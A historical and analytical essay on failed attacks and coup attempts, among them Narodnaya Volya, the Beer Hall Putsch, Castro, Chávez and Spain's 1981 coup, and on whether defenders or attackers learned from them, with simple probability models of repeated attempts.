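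In February 1881 officials thought the badly weakened group was finished, but its success in March convinced them that it was formidable, when it could barely print leaflets. Aristocrats and officials founded a secret Holy League to protect the new tsar and spy on terrorists. The League and its auxiliary guard had more than 15,000 members, and Yarmolinsky describes its work as bungling. In 1882 it negotiated for a truce so that the coronation could go ahead safely. The revolutionaries' representative abroad was delighted, because he could get something from the government in return for a pause that his party was too weak to avoid.

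On 1 March 1887, exactly six years after the assassination, police in St Petersburg arrested members of a new "Terrorist Faction" of Narodnaya Volya who were planning to kill Alexander III. Alexander Ulyanov, Lenin's elder brother, was among the plotters. The state deserves credit for foiling this plot, but it was easier to stop than the one in 1881. Pakhomy Andreyushkin, one of the men hanged, had started university and joined the faction only the year before. By 1881, Zhelyabov and Perovskaya had gained practice from a string of failed attempts, and a spy in the police had protected them between attempts.

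No terrorist killed a reigning tsar after 1881, but the threat to other people grew. In *Terrorism in the Russian Empire*, Rocchi describes a second, much larger wave of terrorism from 1894 to 1916 and finds that it drew many of its goals and tactics from Narodnaya Volya. Lauchlan estimates that terrorists killed more than 10,000 government officials between 1901 and 1914. Most of these officials had no guarded palace like Gatchina to retreat to.

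## How did failed seizures of power lead to later success? The Beer Hall Putsch and similar cases

Narodnaya Volya could kill a tsar, but it had no way of governing Russia afterwards. People who want to take over a state need soldiers, police and officials to obey them immediately. Adolf Hitler lacked that obedience in Munich in November 1923, and his attempt to seize power collapsed in less than a day. Just over nine years later, the president of Germany appointed him chancellor.

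### The putsch

In 1923 Germany had hyperinflation, French troops in the Ruhr and communist unrest in several states. Bavaria's conservative government, which was openly quarrelling with the national government in Berlin, declared a state of emergency in late September and gave near-dictatorial powers to Gustav von Kahr, a former premier. Kahr worked with Otto von Lossow, who commanded the army in Bavaria, and Hans von Seisser, the head of the state police.

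Hitler led the Nazi Party, then based mainly in Munich, and an alliance of paramilitary groups. According to Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923*, Hitler wanted to march from Bavaria to Berlin and set up a national dictatorship, following the example of Mussolini's March on Rome the year before. The plan depended on Bavaria's politicians and soldiers joining in or at least standing aside. Kahr also wanted an authoritarian government in Berlin, but not through a coup led by Hitler.

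On the evening of 8 November, Hitler's men surrounded a beer hall where Kahr was speaking. Hitler fired a shot, took Kahr, Lossow and Seisser into a side room and threatened them with a pistol. Seisser accused him of breaking his promise not to attempt a putsch. Hitler answered, "Yes, that's true, but I did it in the interests of the fatherland," according to Famous Trials' *Bavarian Political Police Report on the Events of November 8, 1923*. With the help of Erich Ludendorff, a famous First World War general, he got all three to agree to take part.

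Then Hitler left to deal with trouble at a barracks, and the plotters let the three men go, apparently trusting them to honour an agreement made at gunpoint. By three in the morning all three had repudiated the coup. At about midday some 2,000 putschists marched through the city anyway. The state police stopped them, and 15 putschists, four policemen and a bystander died in the exchange of fire. Hitler fled, and the police arrested him two days later.

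The plotters struck three days earlier than Hitler had first intended, failed to secure most of the barracks and released their most valuable hostages. Even without these bad mistakes, the putsch would probably have failed, because the police and most of the army stayed loyal to the government. Ziegler, drawing on Kahr's papers, thinks Kahr opposed the coup from the start and only pretended to agree so that he could get away. Whatever Kahr really thought, the putsch failed once conservatives who shared many of Hitler's aims refused to help him.

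### The trial and the release

Treason cases normally went to the national supreme court in Leipzig, but the Bavarian government kept this one in Munich, where it could better control what became public about its own dealings with the plotters. The court excluded the public when witnesses discussed the army's relations with the Nazis. In terms of the five steps, the authorities had traced the attempt to its main author but had reason not to trace it further.

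The presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, sympathised with the defendants. He let Hitler speak for about three and a half hours on the first day and two hours at the end, and allowed him to question Kahr, Lossow and Seisser like a prosecutor. In his closing speech, printed in *Hitler's Speech at the Putsch Trial (February 1924)*, Hitler argued that if Kahr had meant something different by a march on Berlin, he should have said so. The argument was effective because Kahr and his partners had talked about replacing the government in Berlin.

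On 1 April 1924 the court acquitted Ludendorff and sentenced Hitler to five years in prison, the legal minimum, with parole possible after six months. The prosecutor had asked for eight. Two of the three lay judges later wrote that they could agree to convict only because the court had promised probation. German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)* adds that Hitler got probation even though he had a previous conviction. He left prison on 20 December, about 13 months after his arrest and less than nine months after his sentence.

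Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, and the 1922 Law for the Protection of the Republic provided for deporting foreigners convicted of treason. The court refused to apply it because, it said, Hitler considered himself German and had served in the German army for more than four years. The Bavarian police tried to have him deported later in 1924, but Austria would not take him. He gave up his Austrian citizenship the next year and was stateless until February 1932, when the state of Brunswick, whose government included a Nazi minister, gave him an official post that carried German citizenship.

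The authorities banned the Nazi Party right after the putsch, but its supporters ran in elections under other names. In the Bavarian election of April 1924, just after the trial, their list won 17% of the vote, and 34% in Munich. In early 1925 Hitler persuaded the new premier, Heinrich Held, to lift the ban by promising to behave well and respect the constitution, according to The History Place, a popular history website. Hitler had made the Bavarian government a similar promise in January 1923 to get permission for a party congress, and had broken it within the year.

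On 27 February 1925 Hitler refounded the Nazi Party in the beer hall where the putsch had begun. His speech was so inflammatory that Bavaria banned him from speaking in public for two years, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler Gives a Speech upon the Reestablishment of the Nazi Party*. Prussia, which covered most of Germany, also banned him. When he addressed a closed meeting in Berlin in 1927, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported a small audience and lukewarm interest.

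### From revolt to elections

Kurt Ludecke, an early Nazi who visited Hitler in prison in May 1924, later recalled him saying that the party would have to "hold our noses and enter the Reichstag", the national parliament. Outvoting their opponents might take longer than outshooting them, Hitler reportedly said, but the opponents' own constitution would guarantee the result. Famous Trials' *Remarks of Adolf Hitler In and About Landsberg Prison* reprints the account. Ludecke published it in the 1930s, after Hitler had taken power, so hindsight may have shaped the wording.

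Hitler certainly turned from armed revolt to elections, but the putsch was not the only reason. In Ludecke's account, he also says that conditions in the country had changed radically. By then the government had stabilised the currency, and the crisis that made a march on Berlin imaginable was over. Hitler points out that the movement already had 32 deputies in the Reichstag. He was therefore adopting a method that his followers had shown could work while he was still in prison.

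Hitler's change of method after the putsch is closer to textbook substitution than the switch from bombs to hijacked planes before September 11. The police and army had stopped him from taking power by force, so he pursued it through elections. His aim stayed the same, and he made little effort to hide it.

Hitler gave his best-known statement of the new policy in September 1930, as a defence witness at the trial of three army lieutenants in Leipzig. The lieutenants had made contact with the Nazi leadership and promoted Nazi cells in the army. *1930. Hitler's Outburst at Leipzig Draws Strong Reactions and Ridicule* (2024) reprints *The New York Times*'s reports of his testimony. Hitler told the judge that his party would build a "third Reich" by legal and constitutional means. A special tribunal would then try those responsible for the revolution of 1918, and their heads would roll. He predicted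 that his party would be the largest in Germany within three years, and it became the largest in less than two. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republik* notes that Germans came to call this testimony the "oath of legality".

Hitler had reason to say all this whether or not he meant it, since admitting that he was planning a revolt could have led to another ban. His conduct is better evidence of his intentions. He didn't attempt a second putsch, and in 1931 he put down a mutiny by stormtroopers in Berlin whose leader rejected the legal course. But "legal" meant only that the party would not attack the state directly. Its stormtroopers went on beating and killing opponents in the streets.

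### Why did the defences not fit?

The supreme court convicted the three lieutenants of high treason and sentenced them to 18 months in a fortress, according to TIME's *GERMANY*. The court punished a small conspiracy of the old kind, but it also gave the movement's leader another chance to make a speech.

Erich Zweigert, a senior official at the Interior Ministry, tried to widen the case with a long memorandum arguing that the Nazis had pursued revolution from the beginning. He testified that before the 1923 putsch Hitler had given his word not to attempt one. The defence objected that Zweigert had no documents to support his charges, and the court dismissed him as a witness without accepting the memorandum. The police had reached the same view in *The National Socialist Workers Party as an Association Hostile to the State* (1930), a report whose full title also called the party guilty of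 treasonable activity. Parts of the government had therefore completed the third step, reading the failed attempt as part of a continuing threat, but they failed at the fourth, finding a response that fits the next attempt.

A large part of the problem was the 1922 law that protected the republic's officials and institutions against violence. Parliament passed it in a hurry after right-wing extremists had murdered two leading politicians, as the historian Gerhard Schulz describes in his introduction to Maurer and Wengst's *Staat und NSDAP 1930-1932* (1977), a collection of government documents. Schulz thinks the law did little to stop political violence in general, but it did break up secret organisations or push them into legal activity. A party that wanted to destroy the republic by winning elections was already operating legally.

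The law also lapsed in July 1929 because its supporters could not get the two-thirds majority needed to extend it. Parliament passed a weaker version in March 1930. Lawyers generally read the constitution's guarantee of free expression as covering party uniforms and badges, and civil servants were free to hold political opinions hostile to the state. Officials also had to watch the communists, and in the early years of the republic they had worried much more about the left than the right.

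Hitler used these freedoms as arguments. In an open letter to Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, he pointed out that under the constitution all power came from the people, not the government. The German Propaganda Archive has a translation of the letter.

Observers abroad were still watching for a putsch. President Paul von Hindenburg said in September 1930 that he saw no danger of a fascist coup in Germany, and he was right. *The Times* of London was reassured that Hindenburg and his advisers had the last word. A *New York Times* editorial found it funny that Hitler planned to overthrow the republic with the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for changing it. In March 1933 more than two-thirds of the Reichstag voted to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested or driven out the communist deputies, and stormtroopers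 stood in the chamber during the vote.

A suitable defence would have had to judge parties by their aims as well as their methods. West Germany adopted such a defence in its 1949 constitution, which allowed the constitutional court to ban parties that sought to abolish the democratic order. A ban like this might not have worked in the 1920s, given how well the banned Nazi Party's successor did in Bavaria. A government could also have used it against harmless opponents.

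### How much did the putsch explain?

Hitler's 1924 trial for the putsch made him famous across Germany, and Linder suggests in *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler (the "Beer Hall Putsch Trial")* that without it the twentieth century might have been very different. But in the national election of May 1928, four years later, the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote. If the trial had won over a large part of the public, the party should have done better by then.

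The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. Over roughly the same period, unemployment rose from under one and a half million in the autumn of 1929 to about six million. The Depression doesn't fully explain the party's gains, since desperate voters could have chosen someone else, and many turned to the communists. The main conservative nationalist party lost nearly half its seats in 1930. The Nazis gained the most partly because they had a national organisation and an undisputed leader when the crisis came.

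Even at their peak the Nazis had no majority, and in November 1932 their share of the vote fell to 33.1%. Hitler became chancellor two months later because conservative politicians, above all the former chancellor Franz von Papen, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him. They expected to control him in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. One of them, Wilhelm Frick, had been convicted alongside Hitler in 1924 and now became interior minister. Papen's government had already lifted a two-month-old ban on the stormtroopers in June 1932, hoping to win Nazi support.

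In both 1923 and 1933, Hitler needed the support of established conservatives to take power. Bavaria's conservatives withdrew theirs overnight in 1923, and they seem to have learned from the putsch, because Ziegler describes Held's government as becoming Hitler's fiercest opponent. But the conservatives who brought him into government in 1933 were in Berlin, and he had not held them at gunpoint as he had the Bavarian leaders.

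The putsch therefore explains Hitler's change of method and his standing in his own movement fairly well, but not why millions of people voted for him or why Papen thought he could be managed.

The effect of a longer sentence is harder to judge. Dawn's *New German film to shed light on Hitler's trial* reports that Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw argues the cult around him would then have had no chance to grow. Hitler told Ludecke that he wanted no major reorganisation while he was in prison, so that nobody could replace him, and the movement did split into feuding groups in his absence. But with his time in custody counted, a full five-year sentence would have ended in about November 1928, almost two years before the party's breakthrough. The eight years that the prosecutor wanted would have kept him in prison until late 1931. A rival might still have taken over within five years, but a five-year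 sentence alone would not have kept Hitler out of politics during the Depression.

### Castro and Chávez

Two later plotters also failed, went to prison, got out early and eventually took power.

Fidel Castro was a young lawyer running for the Cuban congress when Fulgencio Batista seized power in March 1952 and cancelled the elections. On 26 July 1953 Castro led an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba, hoping to capture weapons and start an uprising. The garrison beat the attackers off, and soldiers then killed dozens of prisoners. Castro was tried in a small hospital room, largely out of public view, but he still gained a platform by later reconstructing his defence speech, which his supporters distributed as a pamphlet.

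Batista released Castro in an amnesty in May 1955, when the regime felt secure. Castro went to Mexico and returned in December 1956 with 81 men on a yacht, the *Granma*. This attempt nearly failed too. An uprising in Santiago meant to coincide with the landing had already collapsed, and the army scattered the group within days. About 20 survivors regrouped in the mountains and began a guerrilla war. Batista fled on 1 January 1959, after the United States had stopped sending him arms and much of his army had lost the will to fight.

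Hugo Chávez, a Venezuelan lieutenant colonel, took part in a coup attempt against President Carlos Andrés Pérez on 4 February 1992. Rebels elsewhere did well, but those in Caracas failed to capture the president. To end the fighting quickly, the authorities let Chávez go on live television and tell his comrades to surrender. He did so, but said they had failed only "for now". The broadcast, which lasted about a minute, ended the revolt and made Chávez, until then unknown, famous.

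President Rafael Caldera dropped the case against Chávez in March 1994. Chávez at first told his supporters to boycott elections, and decided to run for president only in 1997. By then a fellow plotter, Francisco Arias Cárdenas, had won a state governorship. Chávez was still polling below 10% at the end of 1997, but he won the December 1998 election with 56% of the vote, after oil prices and support for the old parties had collapsed.

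| | Hitler | Castro | Chávez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | November 1923 | July 1953 | February 1992 |
| Sentence | 5 years | 15 years | None, as the case never reached a verdict |
| Time in custody | 13 months | 22 months | 26 months |
| Reason for release | Parole | Amnesty | The president dropped the case |
| New method | Elections and appointment | Guerrilla war | Elections |
| Time from the attempt to power | 9 years 3 months | 5 years 5 months | 7 years |

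All three changed their method, but only Hitler and Chávez turned to elections. Castro had run for office before he rebelled, and Batista had closed that route. A freed plotter's choice of method may therefore depend more on which options the state leaves open than on anything he learned in prison.

Whether the defence against Chávez succeeded depends on its aim. It failed to keep him out of office, but at least until 1998 it worked as a way to make him seek office by winning votes instead of sending tanks to the presidential palace. Critics reply that he then used his victory to rewrite the constitution and weaken the checks on his power. Caldera had a good precedent for leniency. During his first presidency, from 1969 to 1974, he had offered an amnesty to left-wing guerrillas, and many gave up fighting and entered ordinary politics.

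These three men are famous because they won, so their cases can't show how often a lenient sentence leads to a second attempt, let alone a successful one. Ludendorff is a useful comparison because he took part in the same putsch as Hitler, appeared at the same trial and was treated more leniently. He was also much better known at the time, but when he ran for president in March 1925, he won about 1% of the vote.

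## When did a failed attempt lead to defences that worked?

Spanish military judges were even more lenient with Antonio Tejero than the Munich court had been with Hitler. Tejero was a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, a paramilitary police force. In November 1978 he planned to kidnap the cabinet at its weekly meeting, but officers who heard the plan reported it, and a court martial sentenced him to seven months. On 23 February 1981 he took the whole lower house of parliament hostage. This time the government learned from the failure, and in October 1982 it stopped the next plot 25 days before the planned date.

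### Spain after the coup of 1981

General Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator until he died in 1975, and many of his officers resented the democracy that followed. They were also angry that the Basque separatist group ETA was killing soldiers and police. Olmeda (2003), in *The Process from Authoritarianism to Democracy in Spain*, blames the first elected governments for trying to appease the officers, and cites Tejero's light sentence as one of several cases in which indiscipline went almost unpunished.

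In 1981 Tejero stormed the chamber with 288 civil guards while the deputies were voting on a new prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets and waited for the other regional commanders to join him. General Alfonso Armada, a former tutor of King Juan Carlos, went to the chamber to offer himself as head of a new government, but Tejero would not accept him. Meanwhile, the king telephoned the regional commanders. Olmeda counts four of the 11 who at first favoured the coup, one who wavered and six who opposed it. The king condemned the coup on television at 1.15 a.m., and Tejero surrendered later that day.

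Spain's 1981 coup failed both because the plotters botched it and because the king foiled it. Olmeda doesn't credit civilian control, because the officers obeyed Juan Carlos as their supreme commander and Franco's heir, and hardly anyone invoked the constitution. The plotters claimed he had encouraged them, but files the government released in February 2026 include a call in which he ordered Milans del Bosch to withdraw his troops (de las Heras, 2026, *Declassification of papers on Spain's 1981 coup gives new insights*). Historians suspect that somebody destroyed the most compromising papers soon after the coup, so the files can't fully settle whether he encouraged the plotters.

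The new government was the first since the civil war without a military minister. On 27 March 1981, less than five weeks after the coup, it gave the intelligence service, CESID, the job of watching the barracks. Until then the army, navy and air force had each watched their own.

CESID was an odd choice because some of its own officers had been involved in the coup. According to Antena 3's *Pedro Sanchez a desecretizat documente despre un puci învăluit în mister*, which relays reporting by Politico, an internal CESID report in the 2026 files found that at least six officers had known of the coup or helped with it. The service then altered documents to mislead investigators. It eventually expelled all six, but a court convicted only one. Narodnaya Volya had similarly benefited from a spy inside the tsar's police. The reform could work in Spain only if CESID also got rid of such officers.

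The trial began in February 1982 before a military court. The government considered the sentences too lenient and appealed to the civilian Supreme Court, and Tejero, Armada and Milans del Bosch ended up with 30 years each. The government also kept the number of defendants small and treated the lower ranks leniently, which gave most officers no reason to rally to the leaders. Hitler had used his trial to make himself famous, but the Spanish defendants accused each other of treason and cowardice. Olmeda thinks this spectacle did more than anything else to discredit the idea of a coup.

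### The plot of October 1982

The next plotters chose 27 October 1982, the day before an election that the Socialists were expecting to win. Their plan was more precise than the 1981 plan. Commandos were to arrest political and military leaders from 8 a.m., take over the palaces and ministries, and control radio and television by 10 a.m. The plotters also meant to free Milans del Bosch from prison.

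CESID was already watching the plotters when one of them, Colonel Luis Muñoz Gutiérrez, visited Milans del Bosch, the imprisoned leader of the previous coup. Holding Milans del Bosch in prison had therefore given the service an obvious place to look for his successors. Agents later found 504 pages of plans in a briefcase in Muñoz Gutiérrez's car. On 2 October the authorities arrested him and two other officers. Nine days later, the defence minister explained the arrests to deputies in the lower house (Congreso de los Diputados, 1982).

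The ministers acted immediately instead of investigating further because they feared the situation could get more complicated. A Socialist politician complained that the investigation had not been very rigorous, and other conspirators may have escaped. But the Japanese police spent four months preparing a thorough raid on Aum, and Aum attacked first. NZPA-Reuter's *Trial of Spanish colonels starts* reported that the accused Spaniards claimed their maps and plans were for a tactical exercise. In 1984 a military court nevertheless sentenced three of them to 12 years and acquitted a fourth.

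The election went ahead, and the Socialists won. Their defence minister, Narcís Serra, spent the next few years reducing the army's power and size. Navajas Zubeldia's *No más golpes de Estado* ("No more coups") describes his method as a carrot followed by a stick. In June 1984 Serra raised military pay, with increases ranging from 15.5% for sergeants to 33.2% for the highest-ranking generals. He then planned to cut the number of officers and other career commanders from 66,505 to 58,223, and those who left early kept their pay. A law of January 1984 had already put the prime minister and defence minister clearly above the generals and turned the joint chiefs of staff from a command body into an advisory one.

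It is unclear how much of the army's later obedience came from these reforms. *Spanish Case Study* (Bruneau, 2000) gives much of the credit to NATO, which Spain joined in May 1982, because Spanish officers who served with its staff learned that civilian control was normal in the best armies. The Local, a news website, likewise calls NATO membership the biggest driving force for change. But the surveillance that began in 1981 is a better explanation for why the authorities caught the plotters in October 1982, since Spain had been in NATO for only about four months and Serra was not yet minister. NATO and Serra's reforms may explain why so few officers tried again afterwards. CESID reportedly stopped one more plot, to kill the prime minister and other leaders at a parade in June 1985, but the government did not prosecute anyone, so no court tested the evidence.

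Bruneau and Olmeda also disagree about what the politicians learned. Bruneau thinks they had pushed the army too fast and became more moderate after the coup, while Olmeda thinks they had been too weak and became firmer. Each view fits part of the evidence, since the government was hard on the ringleaders and patient with almost everyone else.

### The Gunpowder Plot

The English government had also let a plotter go. Robert Catesby joined the Earl of Essex's failed rebellion in 1601 and was only fined, though he had to sell an estate to pay. He then led a group of Catholics who planned to blow up the House of Lords on 5 November 1605, when King James I would be opening Parliament. They hoped to start a revolt in the Midlands and put the king's nine-year-old daughter on the throne.

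In late October an anonymous letter warned Lord Monteagle, a Catholic peer, to stay away from Parliament, and he passed it to the government. On 4 November officials searched the building, saw a man with a suspiciously large pile of firewood in a cellar, and left. The king wanted a second search, and that night the searchers arrested the man, Guy Fawkes, and found 36 barrels of gunpowder under the wood. The police in St Petersburg might have saved Alexander II if they had also gone back to the cheese shop.

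Catesby and three others died on 8 November when a sheriff's men surrounded their hiding place. One plotter died in prison, and the government executed the remaining eight in January. None of the 13 survived to try again. The expected revolt never came, so most English Catholics had evidently not wanted one.

Parliament punished Catholics anyway. An act of May 1606 barred them from practising law and medicine and from acting as guardians or trustees, and it let magistrates search their homes for weapons. It also required them to swear a new oath denying that the pope could depose the king. Unlike the other rules, the oath was meant to distinguish Catholics who accepted the king from those who might support his overthrow. But the pope condemned it, so loyal Catholics had to choose between their king and their church. Parliament did not repeal the act until 1846.

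Nobody came close to blowing up Parliament again under James I, who died of natural causes in 1625. The deaths of all the plotters and closer attention to the cellars are enough to explain this. The laws against Catholics may have deterred a few others, but the ban on Catholic doctors seems to have added little. These laws also kept alive the idea that any Catholic might be a conspirator. In 1678 Titus Oates invented a Catholic plot to kill Charles II, and the authorities executed at least 22 people before the public stopped believing him. A defender who treats a whole community as the enemy may become worse at telling real plots from false ones.

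### Shoes, liquids and underwear

Airline security has faced attackers who kept changing their method. In December 2001 Richard Reid, a British supporter of al-Qaeda, tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, but passengers and crew overpowered him. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that was planning to carry liquid explosives onto several transatlantic flights. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb burned him but did not bring down the aircraft, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

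After Reid's attempt, American airport staff began checking some passengers' shoes, but did not make everyone take their shoes off until August 2006, nearly five years later. The general requirement ended in July 2025. Airports responded faster to the 2006 plot, banning almost all liquids from hand luggage on the day the arrests became public. Within months, they replaced the ban with a limit of about 100 millilitres per container. The United States had only a few dozen body scanners when Abdulmutallab boarded his flight, and installed hundreds more in 2010.

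No one has since destroyed an airliner with a shoe bomb, so the shoe checks may have worked in that limited sense. But later attackers looked for gaps in the checks. In October 2010 the al-Qaeda branch in Yemen that had equipped Abdulmutallab put bombs in parcels on cargo flights, which avoided passenger screening. The authorities found the parcels only because of a tip from Saudi intelligence. In October 2015 a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt and killed all 224 people aboard. Suspicion fell on airport staff, who would not have had to carry the bomb through passenger checks.

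The rules could still have made attacks harder. Each one took away an easy option, which may leave an attacker with a weapon that is less likely to work. But surveillance, a foreign tip-off and alert passengers stopped the plots, and none of these depends much on where the bomb is hidden. After September 11, passengers no longer assumed that they would survive by sitting quietly. They could apply that lesson on the next flight at no cost, whereas the scanners took months to install.

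A simple measure, the no-fly list, could also have stopped Abdulmutallab before he boarded. His father had told American officials in Nigeria weeks earlier that he was worried about his son's extremism. They passed on the report, but nobody added the son to the list.

### What happened when airports installed metal detectors?

The aviation plots are only a handful of cases, and the attackers might have changed their methods anyway. Metal detectors provide a better test of whether defences make attackers switch methods, because there were many hijackings before American airports introduced the detectors in January 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings of American planes in the next three years. But his figures covered only hijackings, so they could not show whether terrorists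 had switched to other kinds of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at several kinds of attack together. They used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and tested six policies, of which the detectors were one. In its simplest form, this kind of model is

yₜ = a + B·yₜ₋₁ + c·Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ lists the numbers of hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and other attacks in quarter t. The term B·yₜ₋₁ allows each number to depend on the previous quarter's numbers for every kind of attack, so an early change can also affect later quarters. Dₜ is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards, and eₜ is random variation. The important part is c, which gives the policy's immediate effect on each kind of attack. It should be negative for hijackings and about zero for the rest if detectors simply stop terrorism, but positive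 for kidnappings as well as negative for hijackings if hijackers switch to kidnapping.

Enders and Sandler found the second pattern. Hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) rose. According to the university's account, for each hijacking the detectors prevented, terrorists carried out about one additional attack that took similar planning, such as a kidnapping.

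The detectors could still have reduced the number of people in danger even if a kidnapping replaced each hijacking they prevented, because a hijacker may threaten 200 passengers and a kidnapper usually takes one or two people. However, Sandler concludes in an article by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. The detectors also helped reduce attacks on diplomats, which fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler call these two kinds of attack complements, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together, whereas substitutes replace each other.

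It is hard to be certain that metal detectors caused the fall in hijackings, because in February 1973, a month after they became compulsory, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Cuba. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. However, a deal with the hijackers' favourite destination might have worked better than a UN convention. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada accepts that detectors reduce hijackings and may push terrorists towards other kinds of attack, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure.

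Even a good defence can go out of date. The September 11 hijackers passed through metal detectors under rules that allowed short knives on board.

### How do these cases compare with the failures?

The table applies the five steps to the cases in this section and to the earlier ones in which the defences failed.

| Failed attempt | Noticed? | Traced to its author? | Seen as a continuing threat? | Did the measure fit the next attempt? | In time? |
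|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder Plot, 1605 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too broadly | Yes against the plotters, but the laws also hit bystanders | Yes |
| Tejero's first plot, 1978 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spanish coup, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shoe bomb, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the next plotters chose liquids | The police were in time, but the general shoe rule took nearly five years |
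| Liquids plot, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the next bomb was in underwear | The rule took hours |
| Underwear bomb, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the next bombs were in freight | A tip-off came in time |
| Narodnaya Volya, 1879–80 | Mostly | Partly | Yes, until mid-1880 | Partly | No |
| Beer Hall Putsch, 1923 | Yes | Yes, but the court protected its allies | By some officials | No, the law was aimed at violence | No |
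| World Trade Center, 1993 | Yes | Yes, but Yousef escaped for two years | By some analysts | Mostly not | No |
| Aum's biological attacks, 1990–93 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Yes | After several months | Not fully | Probably, if the raid had come first | No, by two days |
| USS The Sullivans, 2000 | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the Gunpowder Plot and the attempted Spanish coup of 1981 led to a suitable defence in time. Airliners survived the next few attempts even though the new rules did not address those methods of attack, so other defences or luck can still protect a defender who has not adopted the right defence.

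In England and Spain, the authorities caught or killed the leaders, so none was soon free to try again. But after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, Yousef and his uncle were free to plan the Manila plot. Captured plotters were also useful, as the colonel's visit to Milans del Bosch showed. Arrests are not always enough, though, since Narodnaya Volya killed the tsar two days after the police arrested Zhelyabov.

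Most of the measures that worked were easy and already available. Searching a cellar twice takes one evening, and the Spanish government needed only a decree to let an existing service watch the barracks. The raid on Aum, however, was a much bigger operation. Clear responsibility also mattered. CESID had a clear duty to look for the next coup, whereas in Japan several police forces had separate pieces of the evidence.

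Spain's plotters also had unusually few alternatives. A military coup needs troops, who live in barracks that a government can watch. Hitler could turn to elections when force failed, but Olmeda notes that the Spanish far right had turned to conspiracy because it had already done badly in the elections of 1977 and 1979. A terrorist who wants to kill many people has far more options, which may be why airport security keeps needing new rules.

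These conditions are plausible, but a few famous cases can't prove that they produce success. A feature found in half of all cases has a one in eight chance of appearing in all of three unrelated cases, so someone who checked 20 such features would expect two or three to match by luck. Adding the stairwell improvements after 1993 or the arrests that stopped the 1887 plot against Alexander III would not help much, because they too would be chosen only because they seem to have worked. We also can't know how many of these attackers would have tried again if the defenders had done nothing.

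Spain offers the closest to a fair comparison, since the same officer plotted against the same young democracy in 1978 and 1981. The government took only his second attempt seriously, and its defences improved only after that. Even so, the tougher response was not the only difference between the two cases. In 1981 the public also heard the shooting in parliament live on the radio, and the king publicly turned against the plotters.

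## Do failed attacks teach attackers more than defenders?

Spain's plotters could not try again once their leaders were in prison, but the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, claimed that it would always get another chance. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying for the Conservative Party conference. The bomb killed five people and injured more than 30, according to RTÉ's *Brighton Bombing 1984*, but Thatcher survived. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reprints the IRA's message to her, which said that she would always have to be lucky: "Today we were unlucky, but remember we only have to be lucky once."

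Attackers have some advantage, since a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to work. But the IRA never killed a prime minister. In February 1991 it fired mortars at Downing Street while Thatcher's successor, John Major, was meeting his ministers, and missed. An attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on how many failures it survives and on what each side learns from them.

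### The arithmetic of being lucky once

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success each time, and a failure changes nothing. If p is the chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 34% after four attempts and 65% after ten, and it approaches certainty if the attacker never stops. The IRA's statement relies on this calculation.

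Now suppose each failure destroys the group half the time, because the police arrest its members or they give up. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 45% chance of finishing the group and a 45% chance of leaving it free to try again. If d is the probability that a failure destroys the group, the chance that it ever succeeds is

P = p / [p + d(1 − p)]

That gives 0.1 / 0.55, or 18%, however patient the group is.

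A defender who learns can do almost as well without arresting anyone. If the defender halves the attacker's chance of success after each failure, the attempts have chances of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and even an attacker who never stops succeeds only about 19% of the time. But if the attacker learns instead, and doubles its chance after each failure, the first four attempts have chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and the attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in those four.

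| What happens after each failure | Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 34% |
| Nothing changes | 10 | 65% |
| The defender destroys the group half the time | Unlimited | 18% |
| The defender halves the attacker's chance | Unlimited | 19% |
| The attacker doubles its chance | 4 | 91% |
| The attacker doubles its chance, but the defender destroys the group half the time | 4 | 31% |

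All these percentages are hypothetical, and nobody learns this steadily. In the last row, an attacker who learns very fast but has a 50% risk of destruction after each failure does slightly worse over four attempts than one who learns nothing and is left alone.

If both sides learn at the same speed, the attacker's doubling cancels the defender's halving, so the chance stays at 10% per attempt and the IRA's argument applies again. A defender that only keeps up will probably lose eventually, unless it also reduces the number of attempts.

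### How do attackers learn?

*Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a RAND study by Jackson and colleagues, borrows a model from research on companies. In that model, an organisation must acquire information, interpret it, pass it on to its members and store it in order to learn. The study applies the model in case studies of five groups, including Aum Shinrikyo and the IRA, based on published material and interviews with police and intelligence officers.

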